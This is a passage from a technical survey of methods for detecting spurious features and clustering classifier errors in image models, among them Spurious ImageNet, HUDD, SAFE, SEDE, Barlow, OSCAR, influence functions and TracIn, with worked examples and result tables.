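To see what a direction represents, the researchers changed a plain gray image to maximize αₗ. With an ordinary network this produces meaningless noise, so they used one that can withstand small deliberate changes to its input. The network had 2,048 such directions for each class. From the 128 with the most variation, they chose the ten whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to the class.

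A researcher then reviewed the ten directions for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. For each direction, the researcher saw the generated image, the five training images with the highest αₗ, and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained. An earlier search of single units found 630 spurious features by looser criteria, but missed the bird feeder because the top five units for hummingbirds all showed similar images.

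### Spurious ImageNet

A model may use a spurious feature as supporting evidence, but Neuhaus and colleagues call the feature harmful only if it is enough to trigger the class when the object itself is absent. About 15% of the hummingbird training images showed a bird feeder, and another 15% showed part of one. The researchers looked for feeders without hummingbirds in a collection of 9 million other photographs and on the photo-sharing site Flickr. They found pictures that four networks all classified as hummingbirds, including some of bees on a feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Graffiti similarly triggered the freight car class, and eucalyptus leaves triggered the koala class.

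Spurious ImageNet, a dataset built from these searches, has 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. A model's score is its AUROC for ranking real examples of a class above pictures with only the spurious feature, averaged over the 100 classes. A model that ignored the spurious features would score 1.

The network used for the search scored 0.63. A vision transformer trained on the same 1,000 classes scored 0.85, and one first trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored 0.92. The larger version has classes for some of the spurious features, such as bird feeders and flags, so training rewards a model for telling them apart from hummingbirds and flagpoles. Two models first trained on about two billion web images did no better, at 0.88 and 0.91.

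These scores don't measure how often a feeder causes a model to misclassify an image in practice, because the researchers accepted a photograph only if at least two of four networks had misclassified it. The lowest-scoring network was one of those four, and the researchers picked the photographs from a ranking it produced, which may have made it look worse than the others.

### A comparison on medical data

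Pahde and colleagues tested several of these methods on four medical datasets. Some of the spurious features were already in the data, and the researchers inserted others into one class to create a shortcut.

| Dataset | Size | Real spurious features | Inserted feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, skin lesions | 25,331 images | Rulers, band-aids, skin markers, reflections | Black microscope circle on 20% of melanomas |
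| HyperKvasir, digestive tract | 10,662 images | Insertion tubes | Timestamp on 10% of diseased images |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 28,878 images | Pacemakers | Extra brightness in 10% of images with an enlarged heart |
| PTB-XL, ECG heart tracings | 21,837 recordings | None studied | Static noise in 50% of recordings with a thickened heart muscle |

The networks learned the inserted shortcuts. One classified 87% of the ordinary skin images correctly, but only 28% when every test image had the black circle.

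The table below gives the results for convolutional networks. "In plain view" means the feature formed a group but did not stand out from the other images or units, and a dash means the study has no result.

| Feature | Clustering images by internal relevance | Clustering units by relevance | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Found | Found | – |
| Band-aid | Found | Found | – |
| Skin marker | Found | – | – |
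| Pacemaker | Found | Found | No clear prototype |
| Insertion tube | In plain view | In plain view | Found |
| Black circle | Found | Found | Found |
| Timestamp | Found | In plain view | Found |
| Brightness | Found | Missed | Found |
| Static noise | In plain view | Found | Found |

DORA also found the ruler, as well as white hairs. The brightness change was hard to find by looking at units because their example images didn't obviously point to brightness. One unit did seem to respond to pacemakers, but it had high relevance in every PCX prototype, so no prototype stood out as the pacemaker strategy.

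PCX prototypes can fail to reveal a spurious feature that a model relies on. The accuracy of a vision transformer trained on HyperKvasir fell from 93% to 42% when researchers put the timestamp on every test image, so the model clearly relied on the timestamp. Yet none of its prototypes focused mainly on the timestamp, and they seemed to differ in medically valid ways, so a developer who looked only at the prototypes might have concluded that the model was sound.

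The researchers already knew about most of these features, and they judged by eye whether a cluster showed one. They did not count how many harmless clusters someone would have to review to find a real problem. The search did find some features they had not inserted, including a bluish tint and reddened skin.

### Why a common shortcut can look normal

Most of these methods direct the developer to whatever is unusual, but a shortcut is unusual only if the model uses it for a minority of images. In the ECG data, half of the recordings in the affected class had static noise. These recordings formed a clear group, but it looked like one of the model's normal strategies. PCX found a prototype that covered exactly 50% of the test recordings, the same share that had noise.

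In the invented hospital where 90% of the diseased X-rays had a tag, 450 of the 500 would form the main cluster. Any outliers would be among the 50 without a tag, so a developer who checked only outliers would see the images in which the shortcut was missing. It is safer to look at examples from every cluster, including the largest. Developers should also examine each class separately, because otherwise the clusters may just correspond to the classes. Even then, SpRAy's clusters can be poor substitutes for group labels when one group is very small.

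An unusual cluster may represent a rare but valid sign of the disease rather than a fault, and telling the difference takes medical knowledge. Pahde and colleagues list the bluish tint in melanoma images among the spurious features, but dermatologists recognize a blue-white veil over a lesion as a sign of melanoma. A dermatologist would need to look at the images to decide whether the color came from the lesion or the camera.

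Some spurious features have a medical meaning, which makes the decision harder. Dermatologists draw on the skin around lesions that concern them, and patients with pacemakers are more likely to have enlarged hearts. The drawings and pacemakers are informative about the patient, but neither is a feature of the disease the model is supposed to recognize.

### From a few examples to a full set of labels

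A cluster usually contains only some of the images with the spurious feature. To repair the model, developers may need to know about all of them. Pahde and colleagues find the others by computing a concept vector h from the examples and giving every image a bias score, which is its activations a(x) projected onto the vector:

bias score = h · a(x).

Pahde and colleagues use concept vectors from classifiers to find images with a spurious feature, because pattern-based vectors can rank images in the wrong order. In the earlier example with two units, a tag raised unit 1 by 1, and brightness raised both units equally. Suppose a bright image without a tag has activations (4, 4), and a dim image with a tag has (2, 1). The pattern-based vector (1, 0) gives them scores of 4 and 2, so the image without a tag ranks first. With the classifier's vector (1, −1), the scores are 0 and 1, and the image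 with the tag ranks first.

The labeling then proceeds in a loop:

1. Compute a concept vector from the images known to contain the feature.
2. Calculate the bias score of every image currently labeled as free of it.
3. Have a person check the images with the highest scores and correct their labels.
4. Recompute the vector with the new labels, and repeat until the labels stop changing.

The scores can also help find mistakes in existing labels. Among images labeled as having no ruler or no pacemaker, some with the highest scores did have one. In one skin photograph, the score revealed barely visible marker ink. The study did not measure how much labeling time the loop saves.

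To test the ranking, the researchers used average precision, which is close to 1 if nearly all images at the top of the list contain the feature. They compared concept vectors with the best single unit, using the same layer of a ResNet50, a common convolutional network:

| Feature | Concept vector | Best single unit |
|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Black circle | 0.86 | 0.26 |
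| Timestamp | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Pacemaker | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Brightness | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Concept vectors usually did better than single units, but not in every layer. In the next layer block of the same network, the best single unit scored 0.95 for pacemakers and the concept vector 0.77. In another network, VGG16, average precision for pacemakers rose from 0.16 in an early layer to 0.87 in a later one. In the vision transformer's last layer, it was 0.47. A developer therefore has to try several layers and needs some reliable labels to know which one works.

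AUROC can make the same ranking look much better than average precision does. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the bias score for timestamps had an AUROC of 0.98 but an average precision of 0.43. Few images had a timestamp, so even a small percentage of the images without one could fill much of the top of the list. The person checking the images would notice the low average precision more than the high AUROC.

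Some repair methods also require the feature's location. The researchers produced a heatmap for the concept vector and turned it into an outline by keeping the pixels above a threshold. In the best layer of the ResNet50, 74% of the relevance fell within the timestamp. The overlap between the outline and the true area, divided by the total area they cover together, reached at most 0.68 for the timestamp and 0.16 for the black circle. The circle's score was low because the networks responded only to its edge. The layers that located a feature best did not always find the most images.

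### Making the clusters easier to inspect

*AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) automates more of the inspection. For each image, it averages the network's internal features, giving more weight to the regions that Grad-CAM highlights. It clusters the results, then generates an artificial picture for each cluster to show what its images have in common. When a user marks a cluster as relying on a valid or a spurious feature, the tool uses the similarity between clusters to estimate how likely the others are to rely on spurious features. These estimates can be wrong when there are many classes, because two very different clusters may both rely on valid features.

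Ten machine-learning experts who had not seen the tool before tried it on two models. The first recognized gray hair in celebrity photographs with 98% accuracy. The experts found clusters of images in which it relied on the mouth or eyes. The model classified every image correctly in some of these clusters, so sorting them by error rate would not have revealed them. The experts also found mislabeled images. The second model distinguished waterbirds from landbirds, often by relying on the background. The experts already knew that this dataset had been built to encourage that shortcut, so this was an easier test.

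Eight of the ten participants strongly agreed that the tool helped them validate models. The study had no comparison group working without it, so it can't show how much the tool contributed. When the researchers retrained the bird model with noise over the spurious regions, its accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.4%. The hair model's accuracy stayed at about 98%. The researchers did not report worst-group accuracy, which would have shown more directly whether the bird model still failed on landbirds over water.

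Software can also name what each unit detects, so a developer could search for "ruler" or look for units with unexpected names. Pahde and colleagues mention SemanticLens, a 2025 tool, as an example, but did not test it.

### Checking for a suspected shortcut

The other recent tools need a developer to have some idea of what to look for. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, use a segmentation model, which outlines the parts of an image and names them. Their segment attribution tables list the average relevance of each part:

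average relevance = |Σ relevance of the pixels in the part| ÷ number of pixels.

Combining the tables for many images shows, for example, whether "watermark" usually ranks above "mane". Because the method identifies features by name, the watermark's position doesn't matter. SpRAy would probably split a watermark that appears in different places into several clusters, as it did with the tags in portrait and landscape pictures of horses.

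To test this, Hinns and Martens trained networks to separate horses from zebras and added watermarks to random corners of some zebra pictures. The watermark ranked clearly higher once about 15% of the zebra training images had one. At 25%, the effect on accuracy was still small, with a difference of only 3.6 percentage points between test images with and without watermarks. But the tables could include the watermark only because the researchers had listed it among the parts for the segmentation model to find. They also calculated the tables on test images that all had watermarks.

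They also tested the method on pictures of six activities, such as climbing, that each mostly took place in one kind of setting. A network trained on more varied pictures gave more relevance to the person and generally less to the rock or water. It still relied heavily on the background, which was unsurprising because many of its training pictures had the usual setting.

Some shortcuts don't correspond to a visible feature that can be named. For instance, a network can often tell a patient's sex from an X-ray, and may use it to predict a disease that was more common in one sex in the training data. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with a method called OSCAR, which compares three models: the one being tested, one trained to recognize the same disease on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex.

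OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their relevance in each model, taking the median rank over all test images. It then uses linear regression to remove whatever the balanced model can explain from the other two rankings, and correlates what is left:

ρ = corr(e_suspect, e_sex).

A high correlation means the suspect model differs from the balanced one by relying on the regions that matter for predicting sex. The method needs a label for each patient's sex and roughly aligned images, so that the same region shows the same part of the body in each image.

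In one experiment, Achara and colleagues trained models on X-rays in which nearly all the images showing fluid around the lungs came from women and nearly all the others from men. The correlation was 0.91 for a ResNet50 and 0.79 for another network, and it fell towards zero as the training data became more balanced. They also tried to predict sex from the disease models' internal activations, which worked almost as well for the balanced model (AUROC 0.91) as for the most biased one (0.92). A model can therefore contain information about a patient's sex without relying on it much, so finding that information does not prove that the model uses sex as a shortcut.

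The correlation is not proof either. The balanced model may partly rely on the same shortcut, in which case OSCAR would subtract part of what it is meant to find. OSCAR also combines all images into one ranking, which can hide a shortcut that appears in different places for different groups of patients.

In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) address the last problem by calculating the correlations separately for each image. They make two maps per image, one showing the regions the suspect model shares with the sex model and one showing those it shares with the balanced model. They then cluster the pairs of maps, either assigning each image to one group or letting it belong partly to several.

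They tested this on five datasets, including chest X-rays, skin lesions and microscope images of tissue. A single dataset could contain several spatial patterns with different error rates. Some groups contained a large share of the model's mistakes, so an auditor could start with those images instead of a random sample. The maps also identified regions that mattered for the predictions, since covering the regions shared with the balanced model made classification much worse. As with OSCAR, the auditor must already have labels for the suspected attribute.

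## How are a classifier's errors grouped by cause?

After testing a model, developers can sort the images it got wrong into root-cause clusters instead of searching all their data for faults. The clusters can reveal spurious features and other faults, such as a missing class or a head position that was rare in training. Car suppliers need to know about both because safety standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 require them to identify the situations in which a system may be unsafe.

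### HUDD

Fahmy and colleagues developed HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, or deep neural networks) with the sensor maker IEE. It has seven steps:

1. Compute LRP heatmaps of the network's internal layers for every misclassified test image.
2. For each layer, measure how much the heatmaps of every two images differ.
3. Cluster the images at each layer, and keep the layer with the tightest clusters.
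4. Have an engineer look at a few images from each cluster and decide what they have in common.
5. Collect new, unlabeled images and select those with heatmaps close to the clusters.
6. Label the selected images, and duplicate some so that every cluster has the same number.
7. Retrain the network on these images together with the original training set.

For step 2, HUDD rescales the relevance values in each layer to run from 0 to 1. The distance between images a and b is then

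d(a, b) = √ Σᵢ (Hᵢ(a) − Hᵢ(b))²,

where Hᵢ(a) is the relevance of unit i for image a. This takes a lot of computing. IEE's gaze classifier got 5,371 test images wrong, which makes about 14.4 million pairs, and a heatmap of one of its convolutional layers can have 43,264 values.

Step 3 uses hierarchical clustering. Each image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm keeps merging the two clusters whose union adds the least variation, until only one is left. The result is a tree of possible groupings, and HUDD has to choose where to cut it. For each number of clusters K, it calculates

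spread = (1/K) × Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) × Dⱼ,

where n is the number of errors, nⱼ is the number in cluster j, and Dⱼ is the average distance between two images in that cluster. As K grows, the spread falls quickly at first and then levels off. HUDD cuts the tree at the bend, repeats this for every layer, and keeps the layer with the lowest spread.

This measure favors layers with many clusters. The shares nⱼ/n add up to 1, so the weighted sum is already an average, and dividing it by K lowers the result as the number of clusters grows. At an average distance of 10, two clusters have a spread of 5 and four have a spread of 2.5.

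One of the clusters showed that the gaze classifier had no class for eyes looking straight ahead. The classifier had labeled some of these images "top center" and others "top left", so grouping the errors by predicted label would have separated them. Another cluster also contained images wrongly labeled "top center", but in these the gaze was close to the boundary with "top right". More training images near that boundary may fix the errors in the second cluster, but not those in the first.

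### Selecting images to label

HUDD limits the number of new images that someone has to label. For cluster j, it selects

Uⱼ = (T × s) × (1 − accuracy) × nⱼ/n

images, where T is the size of the test set and s is a selection factor that depends on the labeling budget. Fahmy and colleagues set s to 0.3. The gaze classifier had 132,630 test images and an accuracy of 95.95%, so the total is

132,630 × 0.3 × 0.0405 ≈ 1,611.

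A cluster with 10% of the errors would get 161 of these. Since T × (1 − accuracy) is the number of errors, n, the formula reduces to Uⱼ = s × nⱼ, or three new images for every ten errors in the cluster. HUDD actually selected 1,615 images, probably because it rounded up the number for each cluster. They came from a pool of 72,500, so about 2% of the pool needed labels.

HUDD assigns each new image to the cluster that contains the most similar error, starting with the closest matches. Each cluster takes a limited number of images, and once it is full, its remaining candidates go to their next-closest cluster. The limit is necessary because every new image is closest to some cluster, even if the network would classify it correctly. The method assumes that the new images contain the same mix of errors as the test set.

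A rare cause gets few new images under this formula, so a cluster of 20 errors would get only six. Step 6 then duplicates images until every cluster is as large as the largest, which for the gaze classifier meant 262 images per cluster and 4,192 in total. Each of the six images would appear about 44 times. Training would then give the rare cause as much weight as the common ones, but would still use only six different examples of it.

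### What the clusters contained

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks. The first four used simulated images and the other two used photographs.

| Network | Test errors | Clusters | Share of errors inspected | Clusters matching a plausible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.49% | 13 of 15 |
| Drowsiness (eyes open or closed) | 506 | 14 | 13.82% | 8 of 14 |
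| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 5.38% | 15 of 17 |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.84% | – |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.31% | – |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.35% | – |

The landmark network, which locates 27 points on a face, has more clusters because the researchers ran HUDD separately for each of seven parts of the face. The last column lists 15 clusters for the gaze classifier, but the researchers report 16 elsewhere.

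The share of images inspected is based on an engineer looking at five images per cluster, which comes to 80 of 5,371 for the gaze classifier. The study had no user test, so it doesn't show how much time engineers would save or whether they would identify the right cause from five images.

To judge the clusters without users, the researchers relied on the simulator's records of settings such as head angle and eye openness. For each setting, they calculated

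reduction = 1 − (variance within the cluster ÷ variance among all errors).

If the head angle has a variance of 400 among all errors but only 40 in one cluster, the variance reduction is 0.9, so the heads in that cluster are turned by similar amounts. A cluster matched a plausible cause if its variance reduction was at least 0.5 for a setting that the researchers had listed as risky and its average for that setting was close to a risky value.

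The second condition was easy to meet for gaze angle. The risky values were the eight boundaries between classes, spaced 45 degrees apart. Any angle within 11.25 degrees of a boundary counted as close, so half of all possible angles qualified.

Some of the clusters without a match were still informative. Two head-pose clusters contained faces with visible white teeth. The training images showed no teeth, which stand out in gray images and may have confused the network. Teeth were not on the list of risky settings, so these clusters are better evidence than the matching clusters that HUDD can reveal something new. Some unmatched drowsiness clusters showed narrow, almond-shaped eyes, which the simulator had no setting for, and others showed pupils partly hidden by the eyelid.

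### How much the clusters add to retraining

Retraining with HUDD raised accuracy by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points. Much of this gain could have come from more training data, so the researchers also retrained each network on randomly chosen new images, with the same number of labels. One baseline used all the random images, and the other used only those the network got wrong. The table shows whichever baseline did better.

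| Network | Original accuracy | Better baseline | HUDD | Gain from retraining | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Drowsiness | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 6.38 | 2.08 |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% | 24.06 | 1.40 |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 30.24 | 1.40 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 11.38 | 0.30 |
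| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 12.92 | 0.37 |

HUDD beat the baselines on every network, but only by 0.30 to 2.08 points of accuracy. Random images accounted for 22.66 of the 24.06 points gained on the head-pose network, about two-thirds of the gain on the drowsiness network, and at least 94% on the other networks except gaze, where they slightly lowered accuracy.

HUDD's small advantage can't all be credited to the heatmaps. HUDD also balanced the new images across clusters, which the baselines couldn't do because they had no clusters. It chose new images that resembled errors in the test set, and the researchers then measured accuracy on that same test set. The baselines chose images at random, so HUDD's advantage may be smaller on images outside that test set. The researchers reported only overall accuracy, so it is unclear which causes of error the retraining removed.

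### SAFE

*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents SAFE, a method that replaces the heatmaps with something simpler. It does this mainly because HUDD requires engineers to add LRP to the network, and companies often buy networks that they can't modify. If the heatmaps are important, replacing them should make the results worse.

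SAFE passes each misclassified image through VGG16, a network pretrained on ImageNet, and records 512 features that describe what the image looks like. It reduces these to 256 with PCA, then clusters the images with DBSCAN, which groups images in dense regions. An image is a core point if enough other images lie within a set distance of it. Nearby core points and the images around them form a cluster, and all other images count as noise. The clusters can have any shape, whereas HUDD's algorithm tends to produce compact, rounded ones. For retraining, SAFE selects the new images closest to the core points.

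| Network | Matching clusters: HUDD | Matching clusters: SAFE | Risky values found: HUDD | Risky values found: SAFE | Accuracy after retraining: HUDD | Accuracy after retraining: SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 86% | 86% | 71% | 92% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Drowsiness | 57% | 100% | 50% | 64% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head pose | 88% | 90% | 60% | 80% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Facial landmarks | – | – | – | – | 75.23% | 79.17% |
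| Traffic signs | – | – | – | – | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Eyeglasses | – | – | – | – | 97.04% | 97.14% |

SAFE did as well as HUDD or better on every measure here, although the difference in accuracy for eyeglasses was not statistically significant. It also needed much less time and memory. For the gaze classifier, extracting SAFE's features took 176 seconds and 74 megabytes, while generating HUDD's heatmaps took 3,920 seconds and about 79 gigabytes.

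The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the heatmaps, because SAFE also changed the clustering algorithm and how new images are selected. SAFE's cluster results are medians over ten trained versions of each network, whereas HUDD was too slow to run more than once. SAFE also split the drowsiness errors into about 26 clusters instead of 14, and smaller clusters are more likely to contain similar images. Still, the results show that developers can get useful clusters without heatmaps.

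Attaoui and colleagues also tested the assumption that five images per cluster are enough. They showed 19 doctoral students sets of 5, 10 and 15 images from different clusters and asked what the images had in common. The students picked from a list of possible causes, which is easier than thinking of one. They were right 89% of the time with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen, but these differences could be due to chance. The researchers did not measure how long the students took.

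SAFE uses the tested network only to identify the images it misclassifies. It therefore groups misclassified images that look alike, even if the network failed on them for different reasons. This works well for a missing head position, which is visible in the images. It may work less well for a small hospital tag, because two X-rays with the same tag can otherwise look very different. None of the tests on these six networks involved a known shortcut of that kind.

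### Comparing 99 combinations

The same research group later tried to find out which parts of these methods matter. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* compares 99 combinations of three choices:

- how to describe each image: with HUDD's internal heatmaps, with ordinary LRP heatmaps of the pixels, with an autoencoder, or with one of four ImageNet networks, either unchanged or trained further on the application's own images
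- how to condense the description: with PCA, with a method called UMAP that reduces it to two numbers while keeping similar images close together, or not at all
- how to cluster: with DBSCAN, with a variant called HDBSCAN, or with K-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of K centers

The researchers tested these methods on six car-related networks. To know the true cause of each error, they took images the networks had classified correctly and altered them until the networks failed. They added noise, blur or darkness, shrank the picture, or covered part of a face with a hand, mask or glasses. They then measured purity, which is the share of a cluster's images that have its most common fault, and coverage, which is the share of faults that made up at least 90% of some cluster.

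The researchers recommend combining VGG16, without further training, with UMAP and DBSCAN. This combination had an average purity of 94.3% and a coverage of 96.7%. Combinations with unchanged ImageNet networks had a median purity of 80%, compared with 65% for those with heatmaps or autoencoders. The researchers suggest that heatmaps work less well for faults that affect the whole image. For example, if one blurred face has a shadow over the mouth and another has a shadow over the eyes, the network may respond to different places. The heatmaps would then differ even though blur caused both errors.

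The choice of faults put heatmaps at a disadvantage. Of the 29 combinations of network and fault, 24 came from testing every network with noise, blur, darkness and shrinking. Only five involved an object in one part of the image, where heatmaps are more informative.

The researchers also ran the methods on errors that the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks made on unaltered images. The table gives averages for these three networks, all obtained with DBSCAN clustering.

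| Description of the image | Condensed with | Inserted faults: purity | Inserted faults: coverage | Existing errors: purity | Existing errors: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUDD heatmap | PCA | 55% | 25% | 85% | 86% |
| HUDD heatmap | UMAP | 99% | 96% | 92% | 91% |
| VGG16 features | Nothing | 78% | 58% | 87% | 62% |
| VGG16 features | UMAP | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |

For these networks, switching to UMAP made more difference than switching from heatmaps to VGG16. On existing errors, heatmaps with UMAP had the highest purity of all 99 combinations but missed some causes that the VGG16 combination found. The researchers prefer VGG16 because finding every cause is more important than purity in a safety-critical system. The 99 combinations don't include the original HUDD, because the researchers dropped hierarchical clustering after it did poorly in a preliminary test on head pose.

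Rare faults were harder to find. When the number of images per fault varied, the recommended combination found at least 90% of the faults that each made up 5–20% of the errors. No combination did well on faults that each made up less than 5%.

There is also a trade-off between finding every cause and keeping the list short. The recommended combination produced 174 clusters for 28 faults, about six per fault. VGG16 with K-means produced 19 clusters but covered only 17 of the 29 faults. The researchers estimate that their method saves 91% of the work of inspecting every image, but they assume that inspecting a whole cluster takes no longer than inspecting one image.

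### SEDE

With all these methods, an engineer still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. In a cluster of turned heads, the engineer may not notice that the light also comes from a particular angle. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) introduces SEDE, which describes the cause in terms of simulator settings.

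SEDE starts with HUDD's clusters of real photographs. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and slightly changes the best candidates, looks for simulator settings that produce images similar to those in a cluster. It makes these images as varied as possible so that they don't all share an irrelevant detail such as blue eyes. A second search looks for similar images that the network gets wrong, and a third for similar images that it gets right. A rule-learning program then compares the settings that produced the two groups and might find a rule such as "head turned by more than 60 degrees and light at an angle above 45 degrees".

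Engineers can use such a rule to estimate how often the situation it describes will occur on the road, which is harder to do from a folder of example pictures. They can also use the simulator to generate more images that fit the rule, then retrain the network on them.

SEDE was tested on a landmark network and two head-pose networks, for which HUDD had found 31 clusters in total. Its rules described conditions in which accuracy dropped by up to 80%, and retraining raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. The real test photographs for the head-pose networks all came from one person, so they provide little evidence of how well the rules apply to other drivers.

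The searches took an average of 80 hours with a simple simulator and 400 hours with a more realistic one. SEDE can describe a cause only if the simulator has a setting for it. For example, it could not describe "visible teeth" with a simulator that controls only the head, the camera and the light.

### Barlow

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) presents Barlow, which also produces rules but needs no simulator. The idea comes from fault-tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. Barlow builds a small decision tree that separates a model's errors from its correct answers.

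The tree needs features that people can understand. Barlow takes them from a second network, of the same robust kind that Neuhaus and colleagues used to visualize features. The model under test can be an ordinary one. To analyze it, a developer follows these steps:

1. Take all images of one class, to study what the model misses, or all images the model assigned to that class, to study its false alarms.
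2. Choose the 20 features that reveal the most about whether the model was right.
3. Build a tree with at most three levels of yes-or-no questions about these features.
4. Report the branches that contain many errors.

Each branch has an error rate, which is the share of its images that the model got wrong, and an error coverage, which is its share of all the errors. Both matter, since a branch with an error rate of 100% is of little use if it contains only one image.

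Singla and colleagues tested Barlow on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The model got 30.85% of purses wrong. When a feature that responds to buckles was weak, the error rate was 41.79%, and this branch contained 64.09% of the errors. It follows that the error rate for the other purses was about 21%. The usual measures of a decision tree would make this one look useless. Both branches contain more right answers than wrong ones, so a tree that had to predict each outcome would never predict an error. Barlow's developers instead multiply each branch's error rate by its coverage and add up the results:

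0.4179 × 0.6409 + 0.2103 × 0.3591 ≈ 0.343.

At least one branch must have an error rate as high as this average. The more the average exceeds the original error rate of 0.3085, the better the tree separates the errors.

In another example, 20.93% of the images the model labeled "Rhodesian ridgeback" were mislabeled, and the figure rose to 31.84% when the dog-collar feature was weak. The collar is a spurious feature. A buckle is part of many purses, but Singla and colleagues call it an overemphasized feature because the model seems to depend on it too much and neglect the rest of the purse. The tree can't distinguish spurious features from overemphasized ones, so a person has to.

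The tree also doesn't prove that the model relies on either feature. The features come from a different network, and purses without buckles may be harder to recognize for other reasons, such as an unusual shape. A developer could test whether the model relies on the buckle by removing it from a picture and checking whether the prediction changes.

Unlike HUDD, Barlow uses heatmaps mainly to help people understand the features. For each feature, it shows the images with the strongest response, heatmaps of where the response occurs, and versions of the images altered to strengthen it. Online workers gave 5,971 answers on 1,200 of these displays. For more than 800 features, the workers on average found the feature fairly easy to describe and felt confident in their description. They found the heatmaps most useful in 43% of answers, the altered images in 18%, and both in 32%.

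Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft also used Barlow, each examining two groups of errors. All 14 could describe the features in at least one group, and ten could do so in both. One noticed that the model seemed to use hair to recognize seat belts. The first group contained features that online workers had found easy to describe, which made the task easier. The study had no comparison group working without Barlow, so it is unclear whether the tool helped practitioners find more faults.

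### Describing errors in words

Language models can suggest what a group of errors has in common. One approach uses a network trained on captioned pictures, which represents images and phrases as lists of numbers in the same space, so that a picture of a dog is close to the phrase "a dog". The developer averages the lists for the misclassified images and subtracts the average for the correctly classified ones. Each candidate phrase t then gets a score,

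score(t) = t · (average of errors − average of correct images),

and the phrases with the highest scores describe what is more common among the errors. This needs neither a simulator nor the internals of the model under test. Another approach is to have a language model read captions or medical reports for the two groups and propose differences.

A phrase found this way is only a guess, but the developer can test it with Barlow's two measures. Suppose the phrase for a head-pose network is "visible teeth", and a person checks 1,000 new test images for teeth. If the network misclassifies 30 of the 100 faces with visible teeth and 45 of the other 900, its error rate is 30% with teeth and 5% without. The phrase covers 30 of the 75 errors, or 40%, so the developer still has to explain the other 45.

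These methods can only find causes that the language or captioning model can recognize. A model trained on everyday photographs may recognize teeth and sunglasses but be unable to distinguish a chest drain from a feeding tube. It may also miss a cause that people rarely mention in captions, such as slight blur. The 2026 experiment avoided part of this problem by taking internal features from the chest X-ray network itself and using a language model only to rate them for spuriousness.

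## How are faulty training images traced?

Training-data attribution estimates which training images caused a model's errors. Clusters of errors show only what kinds of images the model gets wrong. For a misclassified X-ray, attribution might identify twenty similar training images that an annotator had wrongly labeled "healthy". The developer can then correct those labels instead of collecting new images.

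The direct way to measure a training image's effect on a prediction is to delete the image, retrain the network and see how the prediction changes. Doing this for each of 1,000 training images takes 1,000 training runs, so researchers usually estimate the effects from a single run.

### Influence functions

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate what would happen if one training image counted slightly more during training. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, write the influence of training image j on test image k as

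influence(j, k) = −∇L(k)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(j).

- L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes.
- ∇L(j) is the gradient of the loss on training image j, with one number for each weight in the network. Training on the image pushes the weights in the opposite direction.
- H, called the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how steeply the loss curves when the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the push from image j into an actual shift of the weights. If many other images hold a weight in place, the curve is steep and the shift is small.
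- ∇L(k) turns that shift into a change in the loss on the test image.

A positive result means that giving training image j more weight would increase the error on image k, so image j is harmful. A negative result means it is helpful.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for ResNet18, a fairly small network with 11 million weights, it has about 121 trillion entries. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore used only the Hessian's diagonal for a very small network, and only the last layer's weights for ResNet18.

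The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which deep networks often don't reach. The loss may then curve downward in some directions, so users add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal, a step called damping. Jørgensen and colleagues cite evidence that a common approximation can be inaccurate in larger networks. Training is also random, so a second run on the same images gives different weights and may give different scores. *f-INE* (2025) proposes a statistical test that accounts for this randomness.

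### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues introduced a method without a Hessian, TracIn, in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). A training step on image j changes the weights to reduce the loss on that image. If image k has a similar gradient, the same step also reduces the loss on k. TracIn adds up these effects over several saved copies of the network, called checkpoints:

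TracIn(j, k) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇Lₜ(j) · ∇Lₜ(k),

where ηₜ is the learning rate, or step size, at checkpoint t. The sign is the reverse of the one above, so a positive score means the training image helped.

TracIn needs a gradient for every training image at every checkpoint. For ResNet18, one gradient takes up about 44 megabytes at standard precision, so users may have to limit the calculation to a few layers. An option that uses even fewer computing resources is to take only the final network and compare the directions of two gradients, ignoring their lengths.

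### Ranking three images

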